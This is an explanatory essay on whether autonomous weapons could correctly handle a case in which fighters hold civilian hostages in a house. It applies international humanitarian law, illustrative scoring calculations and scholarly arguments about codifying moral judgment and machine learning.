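# Would autonomous military robots decide correctly when civilians are present?

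## What counts as a correct decision, and the case of the hostages in the building

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by a human operator. Land mines fit that description, as do the automatic guns that most navies mount on warships to shoot down incoming missiles. Newer designs put cameras and object-recognition software on small aircraft or ground robots, and some could hunt individual people. Governments have discussed such weapons for more than a decade, and much of the dispute concerns civilians and whether a machine ordered to destroy the enemy would hold its fire when it should.

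Whether autonomous military robots would decide correctly depends on what "correctly" means. A robot ordered to kill every enemy fighter in a house could obey by killing everyone inside, but few people would call that a correct decision. The usual standard is international humanitarian law, the treaties and customary rules that bind the parties to an armed conflict. It sets a fairly permissive minimum for their conduct.

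### Which weapons are autonomous

The US Department of Defense defines autonomous weapons in almost the same words as those above, and most critics of the weapons accept that definition. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, explains how the weapons work in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). After a person switches the weapon on, its sensors measure things like heat, shape, speed or radar reflections. It strikes when the readings match a "target profile", a general description of a kind of target, such as one type of tank. The person who switched it on does not know exactly what will set off the strike, or when or where it will happen. None of this requires artificial intelligence, so a mine counts as an autonomous weapon.

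The ICRC's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) uses "drone" for an armed aircraft that a pilot flies from a distance, watching the video and choosing the target and the moment to strike. The same aircraft becomes an autonomous weapon if the pilot no longer makes that choice. Not every automatic function makes a weapon autonomous. The ICRC's definition excludes missiles that steer themselves or lock on to a target a human has already picked.

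Software that only recommends targets is also excluded. Such a program might rank buildings or people as targets. Its errors can kill just as many people, but an officer still decides, however hastily, whether to order a strike.

The remaining weapons still vary widely. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, a December 2025 article in the Texas National Security Review that defends autonomous weapons, counts certain anti-tank munitions and missiles that home in on radar transmitters among them. According to the ICRC, most autonomous weapons in use today attack missiles, radars or warships in places without civilians, with a human supervisor who can intervene. A machine that searches a house for people faces a much harder job, so a good record at shooting down missiles is weak evidence that it would decide correctly there. The ICRC wants a treaty to ban weapons that target people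 directly.

### The hostage case

In a hypothetical case, an autonomous weapon in an armed conflict receives the order "eliminate the hostiles in the building". The building is a house. Sensors show nine people inside: five fighters and four civilians they are holding hostage. Nothing indicates that any of the fighters is especially important.

The machine has four options. It can call in a missile that would destroy the house and kill all nine people. It can make an armed entry, going from room to room and firing at individuals. It can wait and keep watch. Or it can ask a human, sending what its sensors show to a commander and holding fire until an answer comes. (If it asks, and the commander picks the targets, it is no longer acting as an autonomous weapon. The option belongs on the list anyway, because knowing when to ask is part of deciding well.)

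Four variants each change one fact:

- The captors force a hostage to hold a rifle.
- One of the fighters surrenders.
- The captors are about to kill the hostages.
- Fire from the house pins down a friendly unit with wounded soldiers.

Police who storm a house in peacetime work under human rights law, which limits killing much more tightly than the law of armed conflict does. In an armed conflict, the attacker may kill enemy fighters who pose no immediate threat to anyone, and the presence of the other four is the main restraint on the attack.

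### Who may be attacked

The most quoted version of the rules is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions* gives 175 ratifications as of June 2025. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it. However, the central rules are also customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty.

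The first rule is distinction. Under Article 48, the parties must at all times distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and must direct their operations only against combatants and military objectives. Article 51 adds that civilians "shall not be the object of attack". Article 52 defines a military objective as an object that, by its nature, location, purpose or use, makes an effective contribution to military action, and whose destruction or capture offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A house is not military by nature, but five fighters who use it as a position can make it a military objective until that use ends.

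According to the ICRC's legal casebook, the only people an attacker may target directly are combatants, fighters, and civilians who are directly participating in hostilities.

Under Article 50 of the treaty, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Under Article 52, an attacker who doubts whether the enemy is using a dwelling, school or place of worship for military action must presume that it is not. Being unable to tell whether a target is civilian is therefore never a reason to fire, but it is less clear how much doubt triggers these presumptions. The ICRC describes an assessment of whether there are "sufficient indicators to warrant an attack", which suggests that slight doubt does not always forbid one.

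The presumption matters most where fighters don't wear uniforms. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues that soldiers in that position often have to hold fire until someone commits a violent act or otherwise joins the fighting, and that an autonomous weapon could follow the same policy. The article concedes that some participation is hard to see. A lookout, or a man directing mortar fire by mobile phone, may look like an uninvolved civilian.

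### Why the hostages still count

Hostages remain civilians. Under Article 51 a civilian loses protection only "for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities", and being held under guard is not taking part. The captors committed a war crime by taking the hostages, and if they also use them to shield their position, they violate Article 51. Under the last paragraph of that article, neither violation releases the attacker from its obligations towards the four hostages, including the duty to take precautions.

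Under the same article, the presence of civilians does not make a place immune from attack, so the enemy may not use captives to shield a house. The attacker, however, may not dismiss the hostages as the enemy's responsibility. The case is difficult almost entirely because both rules apply at once.

The hostage with the rifle is also a civilian. He is holding it because someone will shoot him if he puts it down, and he has not aimed it at anyone. A robot that treated every armed person as hostile would kill him. Even the article's more permissive test would spare him in principle, because it depends on whether a person is using the weapon against someone, for instance by pointing it at soldiers. In practice, if he is frightened and turns towards the door with the rifle in his hands, a robot might mistake him for a fighter about to shoot. A soldier coming through that door could make the same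 mistake.

### The fighter who gives up

Article 41 protects anyone who is *hors de combat*, or out of the fight. A person is out of the fight when he is in the enemy's power, clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or has been left unconscious or otherwise unable to defend himself by wounds or sickness. The protection lasts only while he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape, so a wounded man who keeps shooting is still a lawful target. The attacker must also spare a person who "should be recognized" as out of the fight, so failing to notice is not automatically an excuse.

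Article 40 forbids commanders to order that there be no survivors, so "Eliminate the hostiles" is lawful only if it means putting the five out of action, with capture counting as success. If one of the five surrenders, only the other four remain lawful targets.

It is disputed whether a machine could recognise surrender. The ICRC points out that no single gesture of surrender has universal legal force. Belgium and France treat a white flag as surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to talk. A soldier laying down a rifle and a soldier about to shoulder one may also produce similar sensor readings. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* replies that the person surrendering must make that intention clear, and an attacker has no duty to guess it. It adds that machines can already recognise patterns such as raised hands and a dropped weapon. The article seems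 right about the law, since the treaty uses the word "clearly". But this does not answer the ICRC's concern that a general target profile would miss gestures any soldier at the scene would understand.

### How much harm is too much

None of the rules so far forbids an attack merely because it will kill civilians. The proportionality rule in Articles 51 and 57 forbids an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be excessive "in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The attacker must therefore compare a prediction of the civilian harm this particular attack would cause, called a collateral damage estimate, with the concrete military advantage it expects to gain.

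No formula connects the two, and the philosopher Maciek Zając (2023) doubts that one could. In *AWS Compliance with the Ethical Principle of Proportionality*, he treats the weighing as three separate steps. He imagines an attack that kills three enemy soldiers and two civilians and gains nothing else. He thinks this might be acceptable in fierce urban fighting and less so in most other settings, but would be unlikely to break the law in either case. The missile would kill five fighters and four civilians, a slightly worse ratio. A lawyer could therefore probably defend the missile on proportionality alone, and many people would find that appalling.

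The danger to the pinned-down unit is a reason to strike. Zając takes a comparable incident from the military lawyer Gary Solis. An American captain under fire, with two wounded men, tried to drive the occupants out of a building by other means and then fired missiles into it, knowing that a mother and child were inside. They died, probably along with some Taliban fighters. Zając quotes the philosopher Thomas Hurka, who holds that a nation must trade its soldiers' lives against those of enemy civilians at roughly one to one, so an attack that kills significantly more civilians than it saves soldiers is wrong. By that standard, the captain's choice was barely acceptable if the two wounded men would otherwise have died. If four hostages had been in the building instead, the strike would have been wrong unless more than the two wounded would have died without it. Hurka's ratio is one philosopher's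 proposal and not a legal rule, but it shows how much the decision can depend on a number the machine may not have, which is how many soldiers will die if it does nothing.

If the captors are about to kill the hostages, rescuing them may be the best moral reason to go in. Yet the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the treaty limits military advantage to gaining ground and to destroying or weakening enemy forces, which, read literally, excludes the rescue of four civilians. Waiting also means losing the hostages, whereas in the original case it may mean losing the fighters. A machine that treated "do not fire" as the safe default would therefore get this variant wrong.

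### The duty to look for a better way

Precautions must be taken before anyone has to decide whether four deaths are too many. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the targets are military. They must choose means and methods that avoid civilian harm or at least minimise it, and give effective advance warning where circumstances permit. Whoever is carrying out the attack must cancel or suspend it if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including both military and humanitarian considerations.

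This is why the missile is probably the wrong choice in the basic case, even if it is proportionate. If an armed entry is feasible, would stop the same five fighters, and would probably kill fewer hostages, the attacker has to prefer it. The attacker also has to consider waiting and asking a human. When nobody is under fire and there is no deadline, asking the commander seems feasible unless the radio link is broken. In the case with the pinned-down unit, there is much less time to wait or ask, because the wounded may not survive a long delay.

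A machine may be held to a stricter standard than a squad of soldiers, because whether a precaution is feasible depends partly on the soldiers' safety. Zając notes that an expendable machine could let the enemy shoot first, which no commander could reasonably demand of a human being.

The published case closest to the hostage case depends on this duty. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, the target is an enemy command centre in a city, next to an office building. Five to ten civilians, such as cleaners and secretaries, are inside the command centre. The article stipulates that the target is important enough to justify up to twenty civilian deaths. A guided bomb would kill everyone in the command centre. A small autonomous drone with a gun would kill all the soldiers and, by mistake, three to five of the civilians, because its software sometimes misidentifies a mop as a rifle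 or a telephone receiver as a pistol. The article concludes that using the drone is lawful and that choosing the bomb instead would be illegal.

The obvious objection is that the bomb kills the cleaner as a side effect, while the drone picks her out and shoots her. The article replies that the commander directs both weapons at the command centre, and that a bomb cannot distinguish between people at all. The ICRC, however, considers each occasion on which an autonomous weapon selects and engages a specific person to be a separate attack that must comply with the rules. On that view, the shot at the cleaner is an attack on a civilian, and low overall casualties do not resolve the problem for a commander who expects several such shots.

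The article has a point that if the only choice is between ten dead civilians and four, it would be perverse to insist on ten. But the example is persuasive because it rules out other options and uses error rates that the article assumes. In the hostage case, waiting and asking are still possible. And no one can say that an armed entry would kill fewer hostages than the missile without knowing how often the machine mistakes a hostage for a fighter.

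### What the attacker knew, and whose decision it was

The legal test applies to the decision, not its outcome. The treaty refers to the harm an attacker may "expect" and the advantage it "anticipates", both of which are predictions made before the attack. A related principle, the Rendulic rule, comes from the trial of Wilhelm List and other German generals after the Second World War. It requires courts to assess commanders on the information reasonably available to them when they acted. The standard is what a reasonable commander would have decided with that information, so a sincere but unreasonable belief is no excuse. Zając would apply the same standard to the anticipated advantage. A commander who badly overrated a useless position could not then use that mistake to justify civilian deaths.

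A body count alone cannot show whether the machine decided correctly. If it checked everything it could and had good grounds to fire, its decision may have been right even if a hostage ran into the line of fire and was killed. Firing through a wall at random would be the wrong decision even if the shots hit only fighters.

The other consequence concerns what counts as available information. An infantryman clearing a trench can hear a man screaming when a pilot overhead cannot, and *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues that the law therefore expects less of the pilot. Applied to machines, that reasoning could set a lower standard for those with poor sensors. The ICRC partly addresses this problem by holding that using an autonomous weapon does not excuse an attacker from precautions that would have been feasible with some other weapon. If soldiers at the door could have told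 the hostages from their captors, a commander who sent a machine that could not would have to justify that choice.

The ICRC, Zając and the Texas National Security Review article disagree about a great deal, but all three hold that the humans who program and launch the weapon make the legal decisions and the machine carries them out. The ICRC draws the strictest conclusion from this. Because the user cannot know which person will trigger a strike, it says, the user must make sure beforehand that every strike the weapon could make would be lawful, across the whole area and for the whole time it is active. Saying that a machine "decides correctly" is therefore shorthand for saying that it does what a reasonable commander could have ordered on the same information.

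### When the law permits and morality may not

When there is doubt, the treaty presumes that a person is a civilian and that a dwelling is not in military use, but it has no presumption for doubt about proportionality. The wording tends to favour the attacker, since only "excessive" harm is unlawful, and the statute of the International Criminal Court criminalises only harm that is "clearly excessive". In Solis's view, close calls are not violations. By contrast, the ICRC's commentary states that the interests of civilians should prevail where there is reason to hesitate.

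The legal philosopher Adil Haque would reverse the burden of proof. In a passage from his 2017 book that Zając quotes, he argues that harming civilians is wrong unless it is proportionate, so attackers need a decisive reason to believe they are justified before attacking. He concludes that "combatants should refrain from attacks that are not clearly proportionate". His claim is about ethics, not about what a court would hold.

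Haque's rule gives a definite answer in the basic case. Five ordinary fighters against four hostages is not a clear case for a strike, so the rule forbids firing the missile. The rule would also be easy to state to a machine that could tell clear cases from unclear ones, but making that distinction is much of the original difficulty. The rule's drawback appears when the unit is pinned down, because waiting until the case is clear may mean that wounded soldiers die when a strike that was in fact justified would have saved them. Haque's rule accepts that risk for the hostages' sake, but a commander with obligations to his own soldiers may not.

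### Four tasks inside one decision

The machine must do four things to decide correctly about the house, and it could do some well and others badly.

The first task is to find nine people behind walls and furniture and tell the fighters from the hostages. A small chance of error on each person becomes a much larger one across the group. If the machine classifies each person correctly 95 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get all nine right only about 63 per cent of the time (0.95⁹).

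The robot must also understand what people are doing. A perfect image of a man with a rifle does not show that someone is forcing him to hold it. The robot would also have to judge people's actions and intentions to recognize a surrender or an imminent execution, either of which can begin or end within seconds.

The third task is to weigh harm against gain. A machine might have perfect information about the room and still be unable to judge whether stopping five fighters justifies the deaths of four hostages, or how the answer changes when soldiers are bleeding outside.

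The last task is choosing among alternatives, which means comparing firing the missile, entering the building, waiting and calling the commander, and comparing them again whenever something changes. A machine that can only decide whether to fire at a target someone gives it does not perform this task, however good its decisions are.

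## Arguments over whether the judgment can be written as an order or a set of rules

An autonomous weapon would probably be given limits as well as a goal such as "Eliminate the hostiles in the building". *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), by Kevin Jon Heller, a law professor who defends the weapons, quotes the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof. She expects them to operate under many preprogrammed constraints, so that nobody will simply direct one to "eliminate the enemy". People disagree about whether anyone could write those constraints well enough for a house with hostages in it.

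### The bare order as a calculation

Some made-up figures show what the constraints have to fix. Suppose the missile has a 95 per cent chance of killing each of the five fighters, so that it kills 4.75 of them on average, and is certain to kill all four hostages. An armed entry would stop four fighters on average, but one hostage would die. Waiting would stop no fighters and kill no one for now.

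A machine that counts only dead or captured fighters scores the missile at 4.75, the entry at 4 and waiting at 0, so it fires the missile, following its order exactly and without malfunction.

If the score also subtracts a penalty, *w*, for each dead hostage, the missile scores 4.75 − 4*w* and the entry scores 4 − *w*. The entry scores higher once *w* exceeds 0.25, so the machine only has to count four dead hostages as worse than one fighter left standing.

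The penalty's effect depends on the probability *q* that the machine assigns to the four being hostages. The expected penalty is *q* × *w* per death, and the machine holds fire only when this exceeds 0.25. With *w* = 1 and *q* = 0.1, the expected penalty is 0.1, so the machine fires.

| Setting | Missile | Entry | Waiting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 4.75 | 4 | 0 | Missile |
| *w* = 0.2, *q* = 1 | 3.95 | 3.8 | 0 | Missile |
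| *w* = 1, *q* = 1 | 0.75 | 3 | 0 | Entry |
| *w* = 1, *q* = 0.1 | 4.35 | 3.9 | 0 | Missile |
| *w* = 5, *q* = 1 | −15.25 | −1 | 0 | Waiting |

The machine fires the missile in three of these rows, each time for a different reason. With no penalty, the order itself is bad, and better cameras would not help. With *w* at 0.2, the machine correctly identifies everyone in the house and the order penalises killing the hostages, but the weight is too small. With *q* at 0.1, the order and the weight would have been good enough if the machine had recognised the hostages. This last case is probably worse than the table shows, because a machine that fails to recognise the four hostages may classify them as fighters and count their deaths as a gain.

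A heavier penalty can only partly make up for poor perception. If *q* falls to 0.05, *w* has to exceed 5 for the machine to choose entry over the missile. At that weight, a machine that sees the hostages clearly will never enter, since entry beats waiting only while *w* is below 4. Waiting may be right in the basic case, but always waiting is a poor policy when wounded soldiers are under fire outside.

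When there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, the law presumes that they are. A machine that multiplies the value of a hostage's life by 0.1 does nearly the opposite, because it discounts the life for that doubt. If the machine applied the legal presumption, it would set *q* to 1 for anyone whose status was in real doubt, and a weight of 1 would then be enough for it to choose the entry.

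In the rescue variant, where the captors are about to kill the hostages, the purpose of the operation is to save them, but the order doesn't mention them. The penalty doesn't fix this, because it could apply to every hostage who dies or only to those the machine kills. With *w* = 5, if only the machine's own killings count, waiting scores 0 and entry scores −1, so the machine waits while the captors kill all four hostages. If every hostage death counts, waiting scores −20 and the machine goes in. With the same order and weight, the decision depends on which deaths the penalty covers, a detail the programmer may never have considered.

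### Why a single weight is not enough

Heller discusses a proposal by the legal scholar Elliot Winter to compare the number of lives an attack will take with the number its military gain will save. Jarna Petman objects that no fixed scale could work, such as allowing one civilian death for each combatant, two for a unit commander and three for a tank. Jeroen van den Boogaard adds that the civilian harm and the military gain are often different kinds of thing, as when an attack on one tank with four soldiers in it would destroy vital civilian infrastructure. Heller agrees with the critics that the quantities cannot always be compared mathematically.

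The hostage case supports them, even though it involves only lives. Suppose one of the five fighters turns out to be a commander whom the machine counts as fifty ordinary fighters, and each fighter has a 95 per cent chance of dying in the missile strike and an 80 per cent chance of being stopped by the entry. The weight needed for the entry to win then rises from 0.25 to 2.7. Only the military advantage has changed, and it depends on facts the machine cannot detect from the doorway. In *Autonomous Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* (2014), Sassòli, a Swiss scholar of the laws of war, accepts that someone must constantly update the system with information about military advantage if it is to apply the proportionality rule.

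A weight also cannot express distinction. A machine with *w* = 0.5 would deliberately shoot a hostage if doing so let it stop one more fighter, because its score would rise by half a point. The law forbids aiming at the hostage whatever the gain. At least part of the law therefore has to be programmed as a prohibition that no score can override.

### Schieman's three difficulties

In *LAWS and the Law* (2024), Kevin Schieman of the United States Military Academy examines what it would take for a machine to follow such prohibitions. Schieman assumes that a lethal autonomous weapon should at least obey the laws of war, and argues that people underestimate how hard this is because they do it so easily themselves.

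He begins with how the rules differ. A computer command is concrete, with one condition and one action. A moral rule such as "treat people with respect" is so abstract that it covers countless situations without describing any of them. Laws mostly fall somewhere in between. Some laws forbid an action, some require it and some permit it, and each kind has to be handled differently.

Several kinds of rule apply in the house. The law prohibits attacking a hostage and requires feasible precautions, a very open-ended requirement. It permits the attacker to kill enemy fighters but does not require it, so holding fire breaks no law. "Eliminate the hostiles", however, is a command. A machine that treated the permission as a command would keep killing even when it had a lawful reason to stop.

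Another difficulty is that the words of a rule may not settle what it requires. Article 57 requires "all reasonable precautions" in operations at sea or in the air, and Schieman observes that almost everything depends on "reasonable". Depending on the standard chosen, the rule could be very strict or require almost nothing. He also describes a gap between what people say and what they mean. When he tells his son not to hit people, he means something closer to "never hit anyone unless they are physically harming you", but he cannot state the exceptions exactly.

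Soldiers fill in what an order leaves unsaid. If they are told to eliminate the hostiles in a house where hostages are held, they understand that they should try not to kill the hostages and that capturing a fighter satisfies the order. For a rule-following machine, someone has to define "hostile", and a simple definition such as "armed person inside the house" would include a hostage whose captors have made him hold a rifle. "Feasible" and "excessive" are even harder to define because their meaning depends on the time available and what is happening outside.

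The remaining difficulty, which Schieman calls global reasoning, is that rules rarely apply one at a time. He cites a 1907 ban on killing enemies "treacherously", which lawyers have generally read as a ban on assassination, although nobody could work that out from the sentence alone. Laws can also be in tension with local orders. The Geneva Conventions protect marked medical vehicles, but in some campaigns against insurgents, the rules of engagement let soldiers fire on unmarked vehicles that seemed to be carrying the wounded, because fighters also used such vehicles to recover weapons and intelligence.

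In the house, this problem arises as soon as one fighter surrenders. Article 41 prohibits making him the object of attack, but the proportionality rule refers only to harm to civilians, and he isn't one. Neither rule by itself specifies how to weigh harm to him if a missile strike is still an option. A commander might also have issued a rule of engagement allowing fire at anyone holding a weapon. The machine would have to determine that this permission does not cover the armed hostage, because the law overrides it.

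Schieman points out that nature has solved these problems in human beings, and he leaves it to research whether engineers can do the same. His argument is strongest against a program that contains the law as a list of conditions and actions.

### The claim that no list of rules could be complete

The philosophers Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) go further, arguing in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* that the obstacle is permanent. The philosopher John Danaher sets out their argument as two premises in *Should We Stop Killer Robots* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2015). The first is that a robot can exercise moral judgment only if moral judgment is codifiable, meaning that someone could state it in full as rules a machine could apply. The second is that moral judgment is not codifiable. The argument concludes that a robot cannot exercise moral judgment.

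Most of the support is for the second premise. John McDowell wrote in 1979 that however subtle a moral code was, anyone who followed it mechanically would eventually reach an answer that seemed wrong. Jonathan Dancy holds that good moral judgment responds to the details of each case without using general principles. Even philosophers who believed in principles, such as John Stuart Mill and W. D. Ross, thought people need judgment to apply them. Purves and his co-authors also rely on Hubert Dreyfus, a longstanding critic of artificial intelligence, who argued that discrete instructions could never reproduce the tacit knowledge behind human decisions.

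Writing a rule for the armed hostage illustrates McDowell's point. "Do not fire at an armed person unless he points the weapon at someone" would spare the hostage, but also a captor standing guard with his rifle lowered, whom the law allows the attacker to kill. Adding "unless he is one of the captors" would let the machine fire at the guard, but it would then have to know who the captors are, which is what the test was supposed to establish. If it identifies captors by whether they are carrying a weapon, it will mistake a captor for a civilian when he hands his rifle to a hostage and keeps a grenade in his pocket.

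The argument alone doesn't show that machines would decide wrongly. An incomplete set of rules can give the right answer in every case its writers foresaw. Unforeseen cases may be very rare for a gun that shoots down missiles at sea, but they will be much more common in a house full of frightened people.

Having the machine ask a human when its rules don't cover a situation is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't address McDowell's point, which concerns cases where the rules give the wrong answer. A person notices the error because the result seems wrong, whereas a machine that has only the rules has no way to detect the error and so wouldn't ask.

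In *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality* (2016), MacIntosh takes nearly the opposite view. He defends letting machines even make and enforce law, arguing that law already works much like an algorithm, and he considers perception harder to automate than legal judgment. That seems about right for the ban on attacking civilians, since the instruction not to aim at the hostages is simple once the machine knows who they are. It is much less convincing for proportionality, because there is no procedure for deciding what is "excessive" that a programmer could copy.

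### Being wrong and acting for no reason

Purves and colleagues distinguish three kinds of mistake a machine could make. It could get the facts wrong, for example by mistaking a hostage for a fighter. It could make a moral mistake, such as deciding that stopping five ordinary fighters is worth the deaths of four hostages when it is not. Or it could make the right decision and carry it out badly, for example by firing half a second after a man has dropped his weapon. They concede that machines might make fewer mistakes of fact and execution than people do.

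Danaher uses invented figures to show why that concession is awkward. In the example, a soldier has sound moral judgment but is slow and often misreads the scene, and so picks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for a machine that cannot act on moral reasons. If the aim is to kill fewer people wrongly, the machine is better despite its lack of moral judgment.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser raise a separate objection. They argue that a just war requires those who kill to act for the right reasons, and that a machine doesn't act for moral reasons even when it does the right thing. They compare the machine to a sociopathic soldier, whose presence in an army troubles people even if he behaves correctly. They accept that the objection might be outweighed if the machine performed significantly better than human soldiers.

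This may be a good reason to oppose the weapons, but it cannot show that a machine would choose the missile. The objection would apply equally to a robot that spared all four hostages. Several other arguments have the same limit. In *Robots and Respect* (2016), Sparrow grants that the case for autonomous targeting in some restricted settings is stronger than critics usually admit, but still finds something ethically wrong with it. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins acknowledge that critics have struggled to explain why it matters whether a person or a machine kills a combatant. In its October 2025 position paper, the ICRC interprets the law as requiring humans to make assessments specific to the context. On that interpretation, a commander could break the law by leaving the assessment to a machine, even if the machine got it right.

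### Telling a frightened person from a threat

In *Killing Made Easy* (2012), Sharkey, a computer scientist and prominent campaigner against autonomous weapons, considers the instruction "if civilian, do not shoot". A computer can carry out any procedure that someone can write in a programming language, so the instruction would work if the machine had a precise definition of a civilian, but the law does not provide one. Additional Protocol I in effect defines a civilian as anyone who is not a combatant, and the 1949 Geneva Convention relies on common sense.

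Sharkey also doubted that a robot's sensors could reveal much more than that something was human. This doubt is less convincing now, as Schieman lists image recognition among the hard problems on which researchers have since made breakthroughs. The rest of Sharkey's case does not depend on sensors. He argues that where fighters wear no uniforms, a machine would need a theory of mind, the ability to understand what other people intend and predict what they will do. He mentions children forced to carry empty rifles, which is almost the same case as the hostage with the rifle.

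In the same year, Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* concluded that fully autonomous weapons could not meet the legal standards. It gives the example of a frightened mother who runs after her two children and shouts at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. A human soldier could recognise the mother's fear and the children's game, but a machine might detect one person running towards it and two people with weapons. The report argues that one way to judge people's intentions is to understand their emotions, which requires having emotions oneself.

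Heller replies that the law is mostly about conduct. A soldier in enemy uniform is a lawful target until he is out of the fight, even if he secretly wants to give up. For civilians who take part in the fighting, the ICRC's guidance is based on the objective purpose of the act, and their personal distress or unwillingness generally makes no difference. Heller also quotes Sassòli, who says of the toy-gun example that a soldier who could see the guns were toys could not lawfully shoot the children, even if they hated him and wanted to kill him.

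The armed hostage is an easier case under the conduct test than Sharkey's example suggests. He is holding a rifle but has not used it against anyone, so the machine does not have to work out why he has it. If his captors forced him to fire at the soldiers, he would probably lose his protection under the same test while he was shooting. That result is harsh, but it would be equally harsh if a human applied the rule.

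The decision becomes difficult when he turns towards the door with the rifle in his hands, because it depends on whether he is about to shoot, and nothing he has already done can settle that. Predicting what he will do in the next second is close to what Sharkey means by reading intentions, even if the legal test refers only to behaviour. The machine has no life to protect, so it can wait for a clearer sign and rely less on prediction. It can't wait as long if there is a soldier beside it.

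Deception raises a similar problem. Sparrow argues that a robot would have to tell a real surrender from a false one, which is harder than recognising raised hands. Heller answers that false surrenders have fooled human soldiers for centuries, and that a machine could learn warning signs such as a man reaching for the weapon he has just put down. A captor might also drop his rifle and sit among the hostages, and a soldier could perhaps notice them shrinking away from him. A machine could in principle learn that cue too, but Heller doesn't show that any machine has.

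His figures also do not fully support his conclusion. He cites a Chinese company's system that sorted photographs of consumer goods into a thousand categories with 94.78 per cent accuracy, and a security product that recognised certain types of weapon with nearly 95 per cent certainty. Neither figure measures how well a system identifies people moving around a dark house. Even if a robot identified each person with 95 per cent accuracy, it would often make a mistake in a group of nine.

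In the toy-gun case, Heller concedes that a human would be better than a robot at seeing that the children are playing if the guns look completely real and the mother shouts nothing that explains the game. But he expects a soldier who is exhausted, terrified and grieving for a friend to get it wrong too. The concession still matters because the objects give no clue in this version, so the right decision depends entirely on understanding what the people are doing.

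### What changes when the machine learns from examples

Danaher's main reply to the codifiability argument is that programmers no longer have to write all the rules. With machine learning, a system extracts its own patterns from a large set of examples, so nobody has to define a rifle, or fear, in words. This undermines the argument's first premise, because a system might learn to make good judgments that nobody could state in full. In Philosophical Disquisitions, Danaher claims only that this is possible, and a system that learns this way may still make bad decisions.

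Schieman considers a more practical form of the same reply, that commanders may need only a machine whose actions comply with the law, whether or not it follows the law in any deeper sense. He has some sympathy with this view, but worries that a machine trained on examples of lawful conduct would not learn that attacking civilians is always forbidden. At best it would learn a very similar rule, such as that attacking civilians is forbidden in circumstances like those in the examples. The two rules could produce the same behaviour for years, then lead to different actions in a house unlike any in the training data. Because people cannot easily see how a trained network reaches its outputs, they could not be sure beforehand which rule it had learned.

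This objection still holds, although part of it is out of date. Schieman describes a machine with no explicit representation of the law, but learned systems can now work with the rule itself. Developers can give a language model the text of Article 51, ask it to apply the article to the house, and get an explanation of why the hostages remain civilians. However, a system could still state a rule correctly and choose a target on some other basis. Tests can measure how often that happens in the situations they cover, but they give less assurance about new situations.

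A designer could constrain the learned system with a fixed prohibition. Ronald Arkin's ethical governor, a component that blocks any proposed attack that fails its coded rules, is based on this idea. The prohibition would help with the danger Schieman describes, in which a machine correctly identifies a civilian but fires anyway because it has learned an exception nobody intended. It would not help if the machine mistook the hostage for a fighter, because even an absolute prohibition would apply only to people the software had labelled as civilians.

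Defenders of the weapons also point out that human soldiers rely on rules and training, and that nobody has trained them for every possible house. The Blog of the APA's *A Neurophilosophy of Autonomous Weapons and Warfare* (2020) accepts this and adds that training gives soldiers experience and agility that help in unfamiliar situations. The comparison shows that a complete set of rules is too much to demand. If people can act correctly without one, its absence doesn't prove that machines will fail. But soldiers also have a lifetime of dealing with other people, and Schieman thinks that even those who break the law usually understand what it requires. A machine needs some other way to handle unfamiliar cases, and the comparison with soldiers doesn't provide one.

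A machine does not need to feel fear to recognise it. Human Rights Watch's claim that only a soldier with emotions can understand another person's emotions is the weakest part of its argument. A system without feelings could learn which facial expressions, tones of voice and movements usually come before an attack, and if it reliably spared frightened hostages, its decisions would be correct. Sharkey's broader demand that a machine be able to predict what people will do is harder to dismiss. Meeting it no longer looks impossible in principle, but tests would have to show that a machine could do so when people are terrified, partly hidden and sometimes deceiving it.

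Heller also expects greater accuracy to ease the problem of proportionality, since a precise weapon causes less unintended damage. Blanchard and Taddeo (2022), in *Autonomous weapon systems and jus ad bellum*, warn against confusing precision, which is a property of the weapon, with proportionality, which is a judgment about a particular context. A robot's precise aim will save hostages if it has chosen the right person, but will make the death of the hostage with the rifle more certain if it has chosen him.

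Even if a machine learns from examples, someone must decide how much a hostage's life weighs against a military gain, because each example needs an answer. If engineers train the machine on past strikes, it learns what commanders did, including their wrong decisions. If they ask experts to mark each strike as right or wrong, the experts will disagree on close cases. A lawyer who follows Gary Solis would approve many doubtful attacks that Adil Haque would forbid, so two machines, each trained on one's answers, could make different decisions about the same house.

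## Arguments that limits on use can replace the machine's judgment

Two machines trained by different lawyers could reach different decisions about the same house. One remedy is for a commander to decide before launch how many civilian deaths the target would justify, so that the machine only has to forecast the deaths and compare them with that number. Zając defends a version of this. He accepts that no software short of human-level intelligence can judge whether harm is excessive, but he thinks critics are wrong to focus on whether a machine could do so. Because people program and launch the weapon, he thinks the question is whether, and in what circumstances, people can make that judgment ahead of time.

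### Which steps software can take

The proposal works only if one person can make part of a proportionality judgment and leave the rest to someone else or to a program. Zając argues that the judgment's three steps can be divided this way.

The first step is the collateral damage estimate. Zając thinks software can handle it because it is mostly physics, typically a question like whether a large bomb dropped on a bridge would bring down a nearby apartment building. Military staffs already have a method for this, which Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) describe in *Out of the Loop*. It accounts for the weapon's precision and blast, the tactics of the attack and the probability that civilians are in the buildings around the target. Zając would also count people who die later because the strike cut off the electricity, such as a patient who cannot call an ambulance because their phone is dead. Power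 stations stay in place, so staff could load their locations into the machine beforehand.

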